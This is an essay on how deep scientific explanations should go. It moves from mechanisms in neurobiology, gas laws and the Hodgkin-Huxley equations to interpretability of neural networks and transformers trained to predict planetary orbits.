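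The opening of the channel is one component of the change in voltage, which is a component of signalling between cells, which is in turn a component of most of what the brain does. Machamer and colleagues find that such hierarchies "bottom out" at parts that a field accepts as basic. In molecular biology and neurobiology, these parts are large molecules, small molecules and ions, and their activities are of four kinds:

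- geometrical and mechanical, such as the turning of the helix
- electrical and chemical, such as the bonding of two amino acids
- energetic, such as diffusion from a high concentration to a low one
- electromagnetic, such as the conduction of an impulse along a nerve

An explanation of the sodium channel ends with charges that repel each other. It does not go on to explain why like charges repel.

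A field may stop at a particular level of explanation because its members see nothing puzzling in the parts they have reached, have no interest in anything lower, or were trained only in certain levels. Neurobiologists who study the behaviour of whole animals stop at a higher level than those who study the molecules of nerve cells. The stopping point also changes over time. In the seventeenth century, a good explanation used pushing, colliding and fitting together. Chemists and students of electricity later added attraction, bonding and energy. Machamer and colleagues hold that no logical argument gives any of these activities a special status, and that what counts as intelligible depends on the period and the discipline.

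The history of protein synthesis shows that a field cannot complete an explanation simply by agreeing to stop sooner. A field's members may try familiar building blocks first, but that doesn't determine whether cells use them. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids line up in the right order by fitting into holes in the DNA helix. The molecular biologist James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule. Everybody understood how a shape fits into a hole, so the proposal made protein synthesis intelligible, as Machamer and colleagues grant, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, where the cell assembles proteins, and biologists found that this RNA was very similar across species whose DNA differed greatly. It could hardly contain enough differently shaped holes to produce all their different proteins. A separate messenger RNA carries the order,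 and its bases form weak hydrogen bonds with those of the smaller RNA molecules that deliver the amino acids.

How deep a field's explanations must go depends on the problem. Biologists rarely need quantum mechanics to discuss chemical bonds, but Machamer and colleagues allow that some problem might require it. Pharmacologists need it to explain why replacing some of a drug's hydrogen atoms with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, can slow the drug's breakdown in the body, even though the two versions have the same shape and charges. A quantum effect on the vibration of the bonds makes those with deuterium harder to break.

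An explanation can safely stop at a part that is invariant, meaning that it behaves the same way under all the changes that researchers in the field study. Someone studying how a drug fits its receptor can stop at the hydrogen atom, but someone studying the effects of swapping hydrogen isotopes can't. The range of changes depends on what the researchers want to know, but once they have chosen it, whether a part is invariant is a matter of fact rather than convention.

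Machamer and colleagues also deny that describing the lower levels is enough to explain a system. Someone who knew every movement of the sodium channel but had never heard of nerve signals would not understand what the channel does. On their view, an explanation has to connect several levels, including the lowest.

### Fundamentalism and autonomy

In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) asks whether lower-level explanations are always deeper. Weslake calls every science except fundamental physics nonfundamental, and defines two opposing positions. Fundamentalism is the view that no nonfundamental science can give deeper explanations than fundamental physics along any dimension of depth. Autonomy is the view that a nonfundamental science can do so along at least one dimension that matters in some contexts. Both positions are modest. A fundamentalist can agree that biology explains things and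 that biologists should continue their work. Someone who defends autonomy can still accept that physics could explain everything biology does, and more deeply in other respects.

Weslake favours autonomy, and argues that the two most obvious measures of depth rule it out. One of them, which Hempel mentioned in passing in 1959 as an addition to the covering-law model, ranks laws by the range of their possible uses. An astronomer could deduce next month's arrangement of the planets from today's using Newton's laws, Kepler's laws, or the bare statement that whenever the planets are arranged as they are today, next month's arrangement follows. All three give the same conclusion with the same certainty. But Newton's laws apply to more possible cases than Kepler's, and Kepler's to more than the bare statement, so the measure ranks them in the order that most people would expect. However, fundamental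 physics aims to cover every physically possible event, so the measure also ranks it above every other science, which rules out autonomy.

Hitchcock and Woodward's measure has the same consequence. A fundamental law holds under any physically possible change, so it is at least as invariant as any other generalisation in each of the ways they list, however one weighs them. The argument assumes that fundamental laws hold everywhere, which Cartwright disputes. Weslake also points out that Hitchcock and Woodward never said invariance was the only kind of depth.

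A convinced fundamentalist could accept the result. Weslake assumes autonomy at this stage because it is attractive and fits scientific practice, so the argument shows only that anyone who wants autonomy needs something besides invariance. Particular cases give stronger reasons for wanting it, and philosophers have discussed the case of a gas most closely.

### One gas, two explanations

Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the example of one mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, in a cylinder with a movable piston. Someone pulls the piston back and the gas expands, while a heater keeps its temperature constant. The task is to explain the new pressure.

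One explanation starts with the position and velocity of every molecule just before the piston moves. It follows each molecule through its collisions, using the laws of mechanics, and adds up the momentum that the molecules deliver to the walls. The other explanation uses the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure, V the volume, n the number of moles, T the temperature in kelvins and R a constant, 8.31 in SI units. For one mole at 300 kelvins, or 27°C, the law gives about 100 kilopascals in 25 litres and about 50 kilopascals in 50 litres. If the heater had kept the gas at 330 kelvins, the final pressure would have been about 55 kilopascals. The law works because almost every arrangement of molecules that fits the initial pressure, volume and temperature leads to the same final pressure.

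Woodward argues that the first explanation omits what the pressure depends on. It shows how these particular collisions produced 50 kilopascals, but not that almost any other arrangement of the molecules would have done the same, or that a higher temperature would have produced 55. The molecular explanation can be used to answer many what-if questions, but not the one that someone asking about the pressure has in mind.

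Weslake replies that no such information is missing. To show that nearly all arrangements lead to the same pressure, a physicist has to apply the molecular calculation to a range of starting arrangements, so the information in the gas law came from that calculation. The laws of mechanics determine what happens for every possible arrangement, including all those that would count as a gas at 330 kelvins. If the facts about molecules settle the facts about temperature and pressure, every what-if question about the gas corresponds to one about molecules, and its answer follows from the laws of mechanics.

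Woodward and Weslake differ partly over what the molecular explanation includes. A record of 6 × 10²³ actual trajectories contains nothing about what would have happened otherwise. Weslake accepts this, but adds that explanations in physics include the laws as well as the trajectories. Woodward also suggests that the molecular explanation lacks the relation between molecular and large-scale variables. Weslake answers that an explanation that leaves out pressure does not address the question, and that one can supply the relation by adding up the molecules' impacts on the walls.

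Weslake seems to be right about what the molecular explanation implies, but nobody could work out those implications. Just describing the molecules before the first collision takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three coordinates and three components of velocity for each molecule. Weslake does not count this against the explanation, and holds that being simpler or easier to understand does not make an explanation better as an explanation. Anyone who thinks explanations exist to be understood will find that hard to accept.

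### Abstraction as a second kind of depth

If the gas law contains no extra information, its advantage must lie elsewhere. Weslake locates it in the range of possible systems to which a whole explanation, not just its laws, applies. Weslake calls this range abstraction and proposes it as a separate dimension of depth. The laws of mechanics are more general than the gas law, but the whole molecular explanation also includes the exact starting arrangement, so it applies only to a gas whose molecules are in exactly those positions. The explanation by the gas law applies to any gas with that temperature and volume. Imbert's preference for explanations that hold in more circumstances rests on a similar idea.

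"Abstraction" has another meaning in the literature on mechanisms. Machamer and colleagues use it for how little detail a description includes, which they distinguish from how many cases the description covers. For example, the scheme in which cells copy DNA into RNA and translate RNA into protein covers almost all life on Earth. The scheme for certain viruses, which goes straight from RNA to protein, contains just as little detail but covers far fewer cases.

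Most explanations apply to infinitely many possible systems, so Weslake uses a partial ordering instead of a number to compare how abstract they are. One explanation is more abstract than another if it applies in every possible case where the other does, and in some where the other does not. This ordering ranks the two explanations of the gas, but it does not rank an explanation of a gas against one of an election. Fundamental physics has the most invariance, and the other sciences trade some of it for abstraction.

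Geometrical explanations show why it can be attractive to stop above the level of particles. A square peg with sides of 5 centimetres will not go into a round hole 5 centimetres across, because the diagonal of the square is about 7.1 centimetres. This is true whether the peg is wood or steel, and it would be true under different laws for the particles inside, as long as the peg and the board were rigid. Tracing the particles would add nothing relevant to why the peg doesn't fit.

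Equilibrium explanations work similarly. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who tend to have sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same happens in reverse if females are scarce. A population would therefore approach equal numbers from many different starting points, which a full history of its births would obscure.

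The proposal has a technical weakness. Someone could make the molecular explanation of the gas more abstract by replacing the actual arrangement of molecules with an infinite list, joined by "or", of every arrangement compatible with the initial pressure. The list would seem to cover exactly the same gases as PV = nRT. Weslake replies that the gas law would hold whether the molecules obeyed Newtonian or quantum mechanics, so it also applies to physically impossible systems that the list leaves out. Weslake concedes that when a high-level explanation applies to no additional systems, the list explains just as well, and we prefer the shorter version for some other reason.

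It is odd that an explanation of an ordinary gas should be better because of gases in worlds with other laws of physics, which no experimenter could produce by an intervention. But the idea of abstraction is useful without this support. Even if the list and the gas law are equally good explanations, abstraction accounts for why both are better than the explanation from one exact arrangement.

Weslake's ranking also concerns ideally complete explanations, which scientists rarely give. The philosopher Angela Potochnik points out that a genetic explanation of how a trait evolved leaves out much about the organism's visible characteristics, while an explanation based on those characteristics leaves out the genes. Since each omits something the other includes, neither is more abstract than the other.

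### Removing whatever makes no difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a procedure from Michael Strevens's 2008 book *Depth* for deciding what an explanation should leave out. The procedure starts with a true and very detailed physical description of an event's causes, from which it follows that the event occurs. The deduction must run from causes to effects, which rules out explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. Strevens then removes every premise the deduction doesn't need and weakens the others wherever the event still follows. The remaining premises describe the factors that made a difference to whether the event occurred.

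Suppose a red 160-gram cricket ball hits a window at 25 metres per second, and any blow of more than 20 joules by a hard object would break the pane. The ball's energy is ½mv², or 50 joules. An explanation of why the window broke can leave out the ball's colour and who threw it. It can also replace the exact mass and speed with the weaker statement that a hard object struck the pane with more than 20 joules, which is enough to explain the break. Strevens's account would have to include much more detail to explain why a crack ran to the upper left corner, because details that make no difference to one outcome can make a difference to another.

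The procedure alone would remove too much. A sonic boom can also break a window, so "either a hard object or a sonic boom struck the pane" is even weaker and still implies the breakage. Strevens excludes this by requiring cohesion, which means that the processes an explanation covers must be similar by the standards of fundamental physics. A stone's impact is similar enough to a ball's, but not to a sonic boom's.

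Strevens also allows scientists to take for granted how a part works, by putting it into what he calls a framework. A biologist can assume that sodium channels open and leave out how they do so. But describing this would in principle make the explanation deeper, so Strevens gives stopping at ions a lower status than Machamer and colleagues do. In his account, the causes come from fundamental physics, and removing details then produces an explanation that a biologist might recognise.

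A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the procedure underspecified. It has to balance generality, cohesion and accuracy, which can conflict, and Strevens provides no way to measure them or weigh them against each other. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the volume of the molecules and the attraction between them, both of which slightly affect the real pressure. Without a way to weigh accuracy against generality, one cannot say whether to leave them out. Weslake is willing to omit such causes for the sake of abstraction, and reads Strevens as holding that omitting something relevant never makes an explanation more powerful.

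### The pigeon and the choice of variables

Woodward has since used the requirement of proportionality to defend high-level explanations, but Franklin-Hall argues that it cannot choose a level.

In the standard example, a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red sees a scarlet target and pecks. Most people would say that the target's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet, since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Woodward's definition of proportionality requires a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this requirement, because the pigeon pecks in one case and not in the other. But a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" meets it too. One can always construct a low-level cause that meets the requirement if one chooses two narrow enough values.

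Requiring the values to cover every way the effect could occur or fail to occur doesn't solve the problem, because it leads to explanations that no biologist gives. The requirement excludes "scarlet or cyan", which omits crimson and green. But it also excludes "red or not red", because the pigeon would peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electric current. The best cause would then be the presence of a red target, food, tickling, a current or any other possible trigger. Franklin-Hall finds that adding a preference for stable relationships doesn't help either.

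Franklin-Hall traces the failure to the lack of a rule for choosing variables, and Marcellesi makes the same complaint about the hexed salt case. Woodward's account accepts as a variable anything that can take two values. Strevens's cohesion requirement would supply a rule that excludes the list of triggers, but fundamental physics would then determine what belongs together.

The criticism applies to only one of two senses of "lower". In the first sense, a lower explanation describes the same cause more finely, as "the car took the bend at 50 miles per hour" does compared with "the car took the bend at over 30". In the second, it describes the parts that connect cause and effect. A driver can relate pressure on the accelerator to the car's speed while treating the engine as a black box, and a mechanic can describe the parts in between. In this second case, Franklin-Hall agrees with Weslake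 that the explanation that includes the parts is always deeper by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, because the mechanic can also say what would have happened if one of the parts had failed. The molecular account of the gas is lower in both senses, which helps to explain why opinions about it differ so much.

### Whether more details are better

Philosophers who write about mechanisms have argued mainly about how much detail a biologist should include in an explanation. Carl Craver, who co-wrote *Thinking About Mechanisms*, criticised Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse as a sketch, because it included the opening and closing of channels but not the molecular mechanism behind it. Critics understood Craver to mean that more detail always makes an explanation better, and replied that leaving details out can improve one.

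According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to shorten it. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes his 2007 standard, which already excluded irrelevant components by requiring a description of "all and only" the relevant ones.

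Craver and David Kaplan developed this answer in 2020, arguing that adding relevant details improves an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast between what happened and some alternative. If the question is why a nerve cell fired rather than staying at rest, the opening of the sodium channels is relevant, but a slight difference in the sodium concentration may not be. The concentration becomes relevant if the question is why the voltage peaked at 50 millivolts rather than 45. By the same reasoning, the temperature explains why the gas reached 50 kilopascals rather than 55, but the position of each molecule does not, since almost any other arrangement would also have given 50.

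This removes much of the disagreement. Both sides can now leave out the trajectories, and they still disagree about whether doing so makes the explanation better or merely shorter. Craver and Kaplan accept that abstraction has real benefits but don't consider them explanatory. Boone and Piccinini argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction, because some abstraction serves to identify the parts and powers that produce a general phenomenon. They have the better case when the phenomenon to be explained is general, since describing what is peculiar to one sodium channel can't explain why sodium channels open.

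### The full trace of a neural network

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can print the complete bottom-level explanation of its behaviour, whereas for a gas that explanation can only be imagined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the straightforward explanation. It is a trace of every calculation the network carries out on a particular input, and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output.

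A very small network can illustrate such a trace. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ represent two light switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The function g replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

h₁ = g(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = g(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The lamp is on if y is 1 and off if y is 0. With both switches on, h₁ = g(2) = 2, h₂ = g(1) = 1 and y = 2 − 2 = 0. This full trace proves that the lamp is off.

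Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such traces are not usually good explanations, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. In a typical language model with 7 billion weights, the trace for a single word would contain roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions. Even for the two switches, a short description explains more than the trace does. The first unit counts the switches that are on. The second unit becomes active only if both switches are on, and subtracting twice its value from the count then gives zero. So the lamp is on when exactly one switch is on.

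The trace has a fault, but it is accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives match the network's own at each layer, and a trace matches them perfectly. It also goes down far enough, since hardly anyone in machine learning thinks multiplication needs explaining. It is a valid deduction from true premises, which is the main requirement of the covering-law model. The three equations behind it can be used to answer every what-if question about the network, so on Hitchcock and Woodward's measure the explanation in words cannot be deeper than they are. Weslake's reply to Woodward is stronger here than it is for the gas, because anyone can do the calculation for a small network.

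Abstraction does separate the two. Suppose someone doubles every number in the first two equations and halves those in the third, which gives:

h₁ = g(2x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = g(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

y = ½h₁ − h₂

Every weight has changed, and so have the intermediate values, but the lamp behaves exactly as before. The old trace no longer describes this network, but the explanation by counting and cancelling still does, except that h₁ now stores twice the count. Strevens's procedure would also leave out the weights' exact values if the lamp came on whenever y exceeded 0.5, because small errors in the weights would then make no difference to the lamp.

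Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a different reason for preferring the explanation in words. They connect understanding with compression, which means replacing many observations with something shorter from which they can be recovered. They add that not every compression gives understanding, since a zip file is no more enlightening than the original. Weslake would object to the trace only because it covers a single case, not because it is long. The two objections usually apply together, because one description that covers many inputs tends to be shorter than a separate trace for each. An exception is a network that has memorised random answers. There may then be no pattern to describe, and a list of answers could be the shortest explanation available, even if it covers very little.

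Franklin-Hall's problem arises again whenever researchers replace the trace with something shorter, because they have to choose variables. A pattern of activations might respond to French text and also to a few unrelated strings of code. One researcher could call it a French detector, and another could call it a detector of French or of those strings. Changing the pattern might alter the output as both of them predict, in which case they need some other criterion to decide which label is better.

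### Candidates for the basic level

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a machine that processes information needs analysis at three levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks, and the two switches can illustrate each:

- The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is appropriate. The lamp should change whenever either switch does, so that someone can control it from both ends of a staircase.
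- The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and what steps it takes. The network counts the active switches and cancels the count if there are two.
- The implementation level covers what physically carries out the steps, which here means the multiplications by particular weights and the chip that performs them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation level, and compare them to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Researchers lack an account at Marr's other two levels. Marr's levels differ from the levels of a mechanism, because an algorithm is not a whole with chips as its parts. A researcher who moves from weights to an algorithm is redescribing the same process rather than moving between a whole and its parts.

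There are at least four candidates for the place where an explanation of a network could bottom out.

| Candidate | Marr's level | Reason to stop there | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Implementation | Together with the layout, they determine every output | A single weight usually has no function that anyone can name |
| Neurons, the network's single units | Implementation, or algorithmic if a unit has one clear role | Researchers can easily locate them and change them | One unit often responds to several unrelated things |
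| Features | Algorithmic | They can serve as the variables of a computation that people can follow | Researchers have to find them, and may find the wrong ones |
| Training dynamics, the way the weights change during training | None | They show why the network has these weights and not others | They are earlier causes, not parts of the finished network |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour features, which they compare to the unseen particles that physicists had to posit and then discover. Positing features is risky because a sparse autoencoder assumes that each one is a direction in activation space and that few are active at once. If a network stores some information in another form, the labelled directions could make its behaviour intelligible, as Gamow's holes did for protein synthesis, without being what the network uses.

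Unlike the other three, training dynamics concern a network's history, as the motive concerned the history of the bicycle theft. They can explain why a network came to count switches instead of memorising the four combinations, but researchers still have to find out which of the two the finished network does. Theories of training therefore give deeper explanations only of how networks acquire their behaviour.

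How far down to explain a neural network, whether to features, neurons or weights, depends on the explanation's purpose, as it does for the hydrogen atom. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any interpretation of a network is relative to a scale of precision and a way of measuring it. Someone who wants to make a model's answers more polite may be able to treat a feature as basic even if it occasionally responds to the wrong text. But that isn't enough to guarantee that a model will never reveal a password, because the guarantee has to cover the rare inputs on which the feature responds wrongly.

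## What a fit to data explains and what it leaves out

An explanation that stops at molecules or features still describes some of a system's parts. A fit to data may describe none of them, yet it can predict the system's behaviour as well as a theory does. In Weslake's planetary example, Newton's laws, Kepler's laws and the bare statement about today's arrangement predict next month's arrangement equally well, but they differ in which other questions they can be used to answer. If Mars were one degree further along its orbit today, Kepler's laws could still be used to predict next month's arrangement, but the bare statement could not.

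Johannes Kepler found these laws in the early seventeenth century by fitting curves to records of where the planets had been. The third law relates the length of a planet's year, T, to its average distance from the sun, a:

T² = a³

Both quantities are multiples of the Earth's, so a planet four times as far from the sun as the Earth would take eight years to go round. Newton's laws give a fuller formula, in which M is the mass of the sun and m that of the planet:

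T² = 4π²a³ / G(M + m)

If the sun had twice its mass, a planet at the Earth's distance would complete its orbit in 258 days. Kepler's formula has no variable for the sun's mass and would still give 365. Newton's formula also explains why Kepler's works so well. Even Jupiter, the heaviest planet, has only about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so the combined mass of sun and planet, M + m, is almost the same for every planet. Jupiter's year, nearly twelve Earth years long, is about two days shorter than Kepler's law implies.

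### The sodium current in a nerve fibre

Kepler's laws contain no mechanism at all, but many scientific models combine physical theory with fitted formulas. Philosophers have argued most about a set of equations for the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, based them on experiments with a nerve fibre of the squid that is thick enough to hold an electrode. They used a voltage clamp, a device that suddenly changes the voltage across the fibre's membrane and then holds it at the new value while the experimenter records the current. For the current I that sodium ions carry, their equation is:

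I = g·m³·h·(V − E)

V is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value, and E is the value of V at which as much sodium would flow out as in. The constant g is the membrane's greatest possible conductance for sodium, that is, how easily the ions can cross. The variables m and h lie between 0 and 1. A rise in m lets sodium through, and a slower fall in h shuts the flow off again. Both change at rates that depend on the voltage:

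dm/dt = αₘ(1 − m) − βₘm, where αₘ = 0.1(V + 25) / (exp[(V + 25)/10] − 1) and βₘ = 4 exp(V/18)

dh/dt = αₕ(1 − h) − βₕh, where αₕ = 0.07 exp(V/20) and βₕ = 1 / (exp[(V + 30)/10] + 1)

The rates are per millisecond, for V in millivolts and a temperature of 6.3°C. Hodgkin and Huxley counted V as negative when the inside of the fibre is less negative than at rest. At rest, m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so m³h is below 0.0001 and hardly any sodium crosses the membrane. If the clamp then changes V to −50, m³h rises to about 0.17 within a millisecond because m responds quickly, but it is back to 0.01 after five milliseconds because h has fallen. The sodium current therefore rises sharply and then falls, even though the voltage stays constant.

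Only some of the equation came from physical theory.

| Part of the equation | Where it came from | Possible physical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| V − E | Electrical theory, with E set by the sodium concentrations on the two sides | Ions flow faster the further the voltage is from balance |
| m³ | Fit to the delayed rise of the conductance | Three particles must all be in place before sodium can cross |
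| h | Fit to the later fall | Another particle blocks the way |
| The α and β rates | Fits to clamp records at many voltages | The voltage moves charged particles within the membrane |
| g | Fit to the size of the conductance | Conductance when every path is open |

The cube shows how the fitting worked. After a change in voltage the conductance rises with a delay, but when the voltage returns to rest it falls without delay. If each of three particles is in place with probability m, all three are in place with probability m³, which grows slowly at first. As *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains, the path closes as soon as a single particle moves back, so closing has no delay. For potassium, Hodgkin and Huxley used a fourth power. A fifth or sixth might have matched the data better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

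Hodgkin and Huxley did learn something about the mechanism from their experiments. They had originally supposed that a negatively charged carrier molecule took each sodium ion across the membrane, which should have produced a large outward current before the inward one. They found no sign of that outward current. They also found that the sodium conductance could grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 4-millivolt change in membrane potential. A particle with a single charge would need about 25 millivolts for the same effect, so they concluded that some component of the membrane behaves as though it carries about six charges.

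Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equations, which they had fitted only to the clamp records, to calculate the shape and speed of the impulse in an unclamped fibre. They obtained a speed of 18.8 metres per second, close to the measured 21.2. Yet they insisted that this success did not make the equations "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes. Equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well, so the agreement was no evidence for the moving particles. They did consider it established that permeability changes of this kind are a "sufficient explanation" of the impulse and many related phenomena.

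### Whether a model's variables must match parts

Craver complains that the model is only a sketch, and Hodgkin and Huxley were themselves cautious about it, since their equations describe the changes in conductance without explaining them. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* points out that the two men did not know how the ions got through the membrane. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, their papers never refer to ion channels.

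Kaplan and Craver made this criticism into a general requirement in a 2011 paper on mathematical models in neuroscience. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The match does not have to be complete. Their main target was a 1985 equation by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz about people who wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, they switch involuntarily to a mirror-image movement. The equation describes how far the fingers are out of step, as an angle φ:

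dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ = 0 is the mirror-image movement and φ = 180° the parallel one. The parallel movement is stable only while b/a is above 1/4, so the equation reproduces the switch if b/a falls as the fingers speed up. But Haken and colleagues chose the terms to match the behaviour, and a and b do not stand for any part of the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the equation only describes the switch.

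The sodium equation meets this standard better than its critics sometimes suggest. V, E and the ionic currents correspond to real quantities in the fibre, and h partly does too. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas washed the inside of squid fibres with pronase, an enzyme that digests protein. The sodium conductance still rose when the voltage changed, but it no longer shut off, as if they had held h constant. The cube corresponds less well to the sodium channel, which is a protein with four similar sections, not three. Later experiments also found that the channel's closing depends on its opening, whereas the equations treat m and h as independent.

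Arnon Levy defended the model in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014). A patch of membrane contains many channels that open and close abruptly. The voltage of the whole cell depends on how many are open, but hardly at all on which ones. Levy argues that by describing only the total, Hodgkin and Huxley left out nothing that matters to the impulse, much as the gas law leaves out the positions of molecules. This is a strong reply if the impulse is what needs explaining, because a neurobiologist can use the equations to work out how it would change if the sodium conductance were halved. If the rise in conductance itself needs explaining, Craver is right that the equations don't explain it, because they only describe how it depends on voltage and time.

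In *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations*, Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014) rejects the mapping requirement more thoroughly. One example is normalisation, in which a nerve cell's response is roughly its own input divided by a constant plus the total input to its neighbours. With an input of 10, a total of 100 and a constant of 10, the response is 10/110, or 0.09. If the scene becomes ten times as bright, the response rises only to 100/1010, or 0.10. So the cell signals contrast rather than overall brightness. Neuroscientists have found this computation in the smell system of fruit flies and the visual cortex of mammals, which use different cellular machinery to carry it out. Chirimuuta argues that describing the machinery cannot explain why the computation is so common. On this account, it is common because it codes information efficiently, and that explanation does not require mapping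 the equation onto parts.

A supporter of mechanisms can accept that efficiency explains why animals have cells that normalise, and still ask how any particular cell does it. The efficiency argument does not help a pharmacologist predict which drug would disrupt the computation, but it does help answer what nerve cells might do in an animal whose surroundings never varied in brightness. Chirimuuta's cases therefore show that some explanations don't need to describe a system's parts, but not that every equation that fits the data explains something. The finger equation fits the data, but has neither a mechanism nor an efficiency argument behind it.

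### Why a false model can predict better than a true one

Hodgkin and Huxley's suspicion that very different equations would fit equally well applies to much of statistics. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs x into outputs y. Statisticians in the data-modelling culture assume a particular kind of process inside the box, such as a straight-line relationship plus random error. They estimate its constants, check the fit and treat the constants as information about nature. Statisticians in the algorithmic culture treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function that predicts y from x and judge it by its accuracy on data they did not use to build it.

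Breiman estimated that 98 percent of statisticians analysed data by assuming a model of how the data were generated, and thought this had led them to dubious conclusions. Someone who picks 5 out of 30 possible variables for a regression has about 140,000 combinations to choose from. Many of these usually have an error within 1 percent of the lowest, but they differ on which variables matter, so a good fit is not enough to show that a regression has picked the right ones. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

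Breiman's remedy was to put predictive accuracy first and to learn about nature from whichever model predicts best. The statistician David Cox objected in a published comment that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in which the data were collected. He gave the example of estimating how many cancers the United States would avoid by reducing the medical use of X-rays by 10 percent. Testing a model on more records from the hospitals that supplied its data would not show whether its estimate was right.

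Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, showed why the most predictive model may not even be the true one. Suppose f(x) is the true average outcome for an input x, and f̂(x) is a model's estimate of it from a limited sample. The expected squared error in predicting a new outcome is the sum of three terms:

error = Var(Y) + [E f̂(x) − f(x)]² + Var(f̂(x))

The first term is random variation in the outcome Y, which no model can remove. The second is the square of the bias, which is how far off the model would be on average over many samples. The third is the variance of the estimate, which arises because each sample gives slightly different constants. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict needs the lowest total and may accept some bias to reduce the variance.

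Suppose a kiosk's daily ice-cream sales depend on temperature and, very slightly, on humidity, which varies independently of temperature. A typical change in humidity alters sales by 1, while random daily variation is about 10. Leaving humidity out of the model adds 1² = 1 to the squared error. Including it means estimating its effect from the data, which adds about 10²/n after n days of records. With 25 days this is 4, so the false model, which omits humidity, predicts better, but with 400 days it is 0.25 and the true model predicts better. Even after 25 days, though, the false model wrongly implies that a change in humidity would not affect sales.

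Shmueli lists other conditions that favour a model that omits some causes, such as noisy data and a strong correlation between the omitted variables and those already included. More data reduces the variance but does not solve Breiman's problem. If two variables always rise and fall together, a model that uses the wrong one can predict perfectly no matter how many records there are.

### Networks trained on orbits

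Neural networks belong to Breiman's algorithmic culture. Researchers train them to predict stars, storms or proteins without specifying the underlying process, and some hope that a network that predicts well enough will have discovered it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a problem whose answer is known. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would go next.

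The model's predictions of planets' positions became very accurate, even for solar systems it had not been trained on. They accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, their average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues then examined how the network adapted to new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything else about a simulated system. A network that relied on these quantities should be able to learn a simple function of them from a few examples, and should treat systems in similar states alike. The researchers trained separate copies of the network on 100 small datasets of such examples. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

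In a more direct test, the researchers trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses and positions to a simple predictor that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from this predictor's answers every time, so the search did not cause the network's failure.

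An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, since heavy and light planets at the same distance from a sun move alike. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force readings from every test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also gave a smaller test to three chatbots from 2025, with mostly poor results. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

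The result does not show that transformers cannot represent forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never learned this well enough to calculate distances reliably. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

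They then varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

A network restricted to two positions has to calculate something like the last term, the effect of gravity. Liu and colleagues checked this by fitting probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the network's activations.

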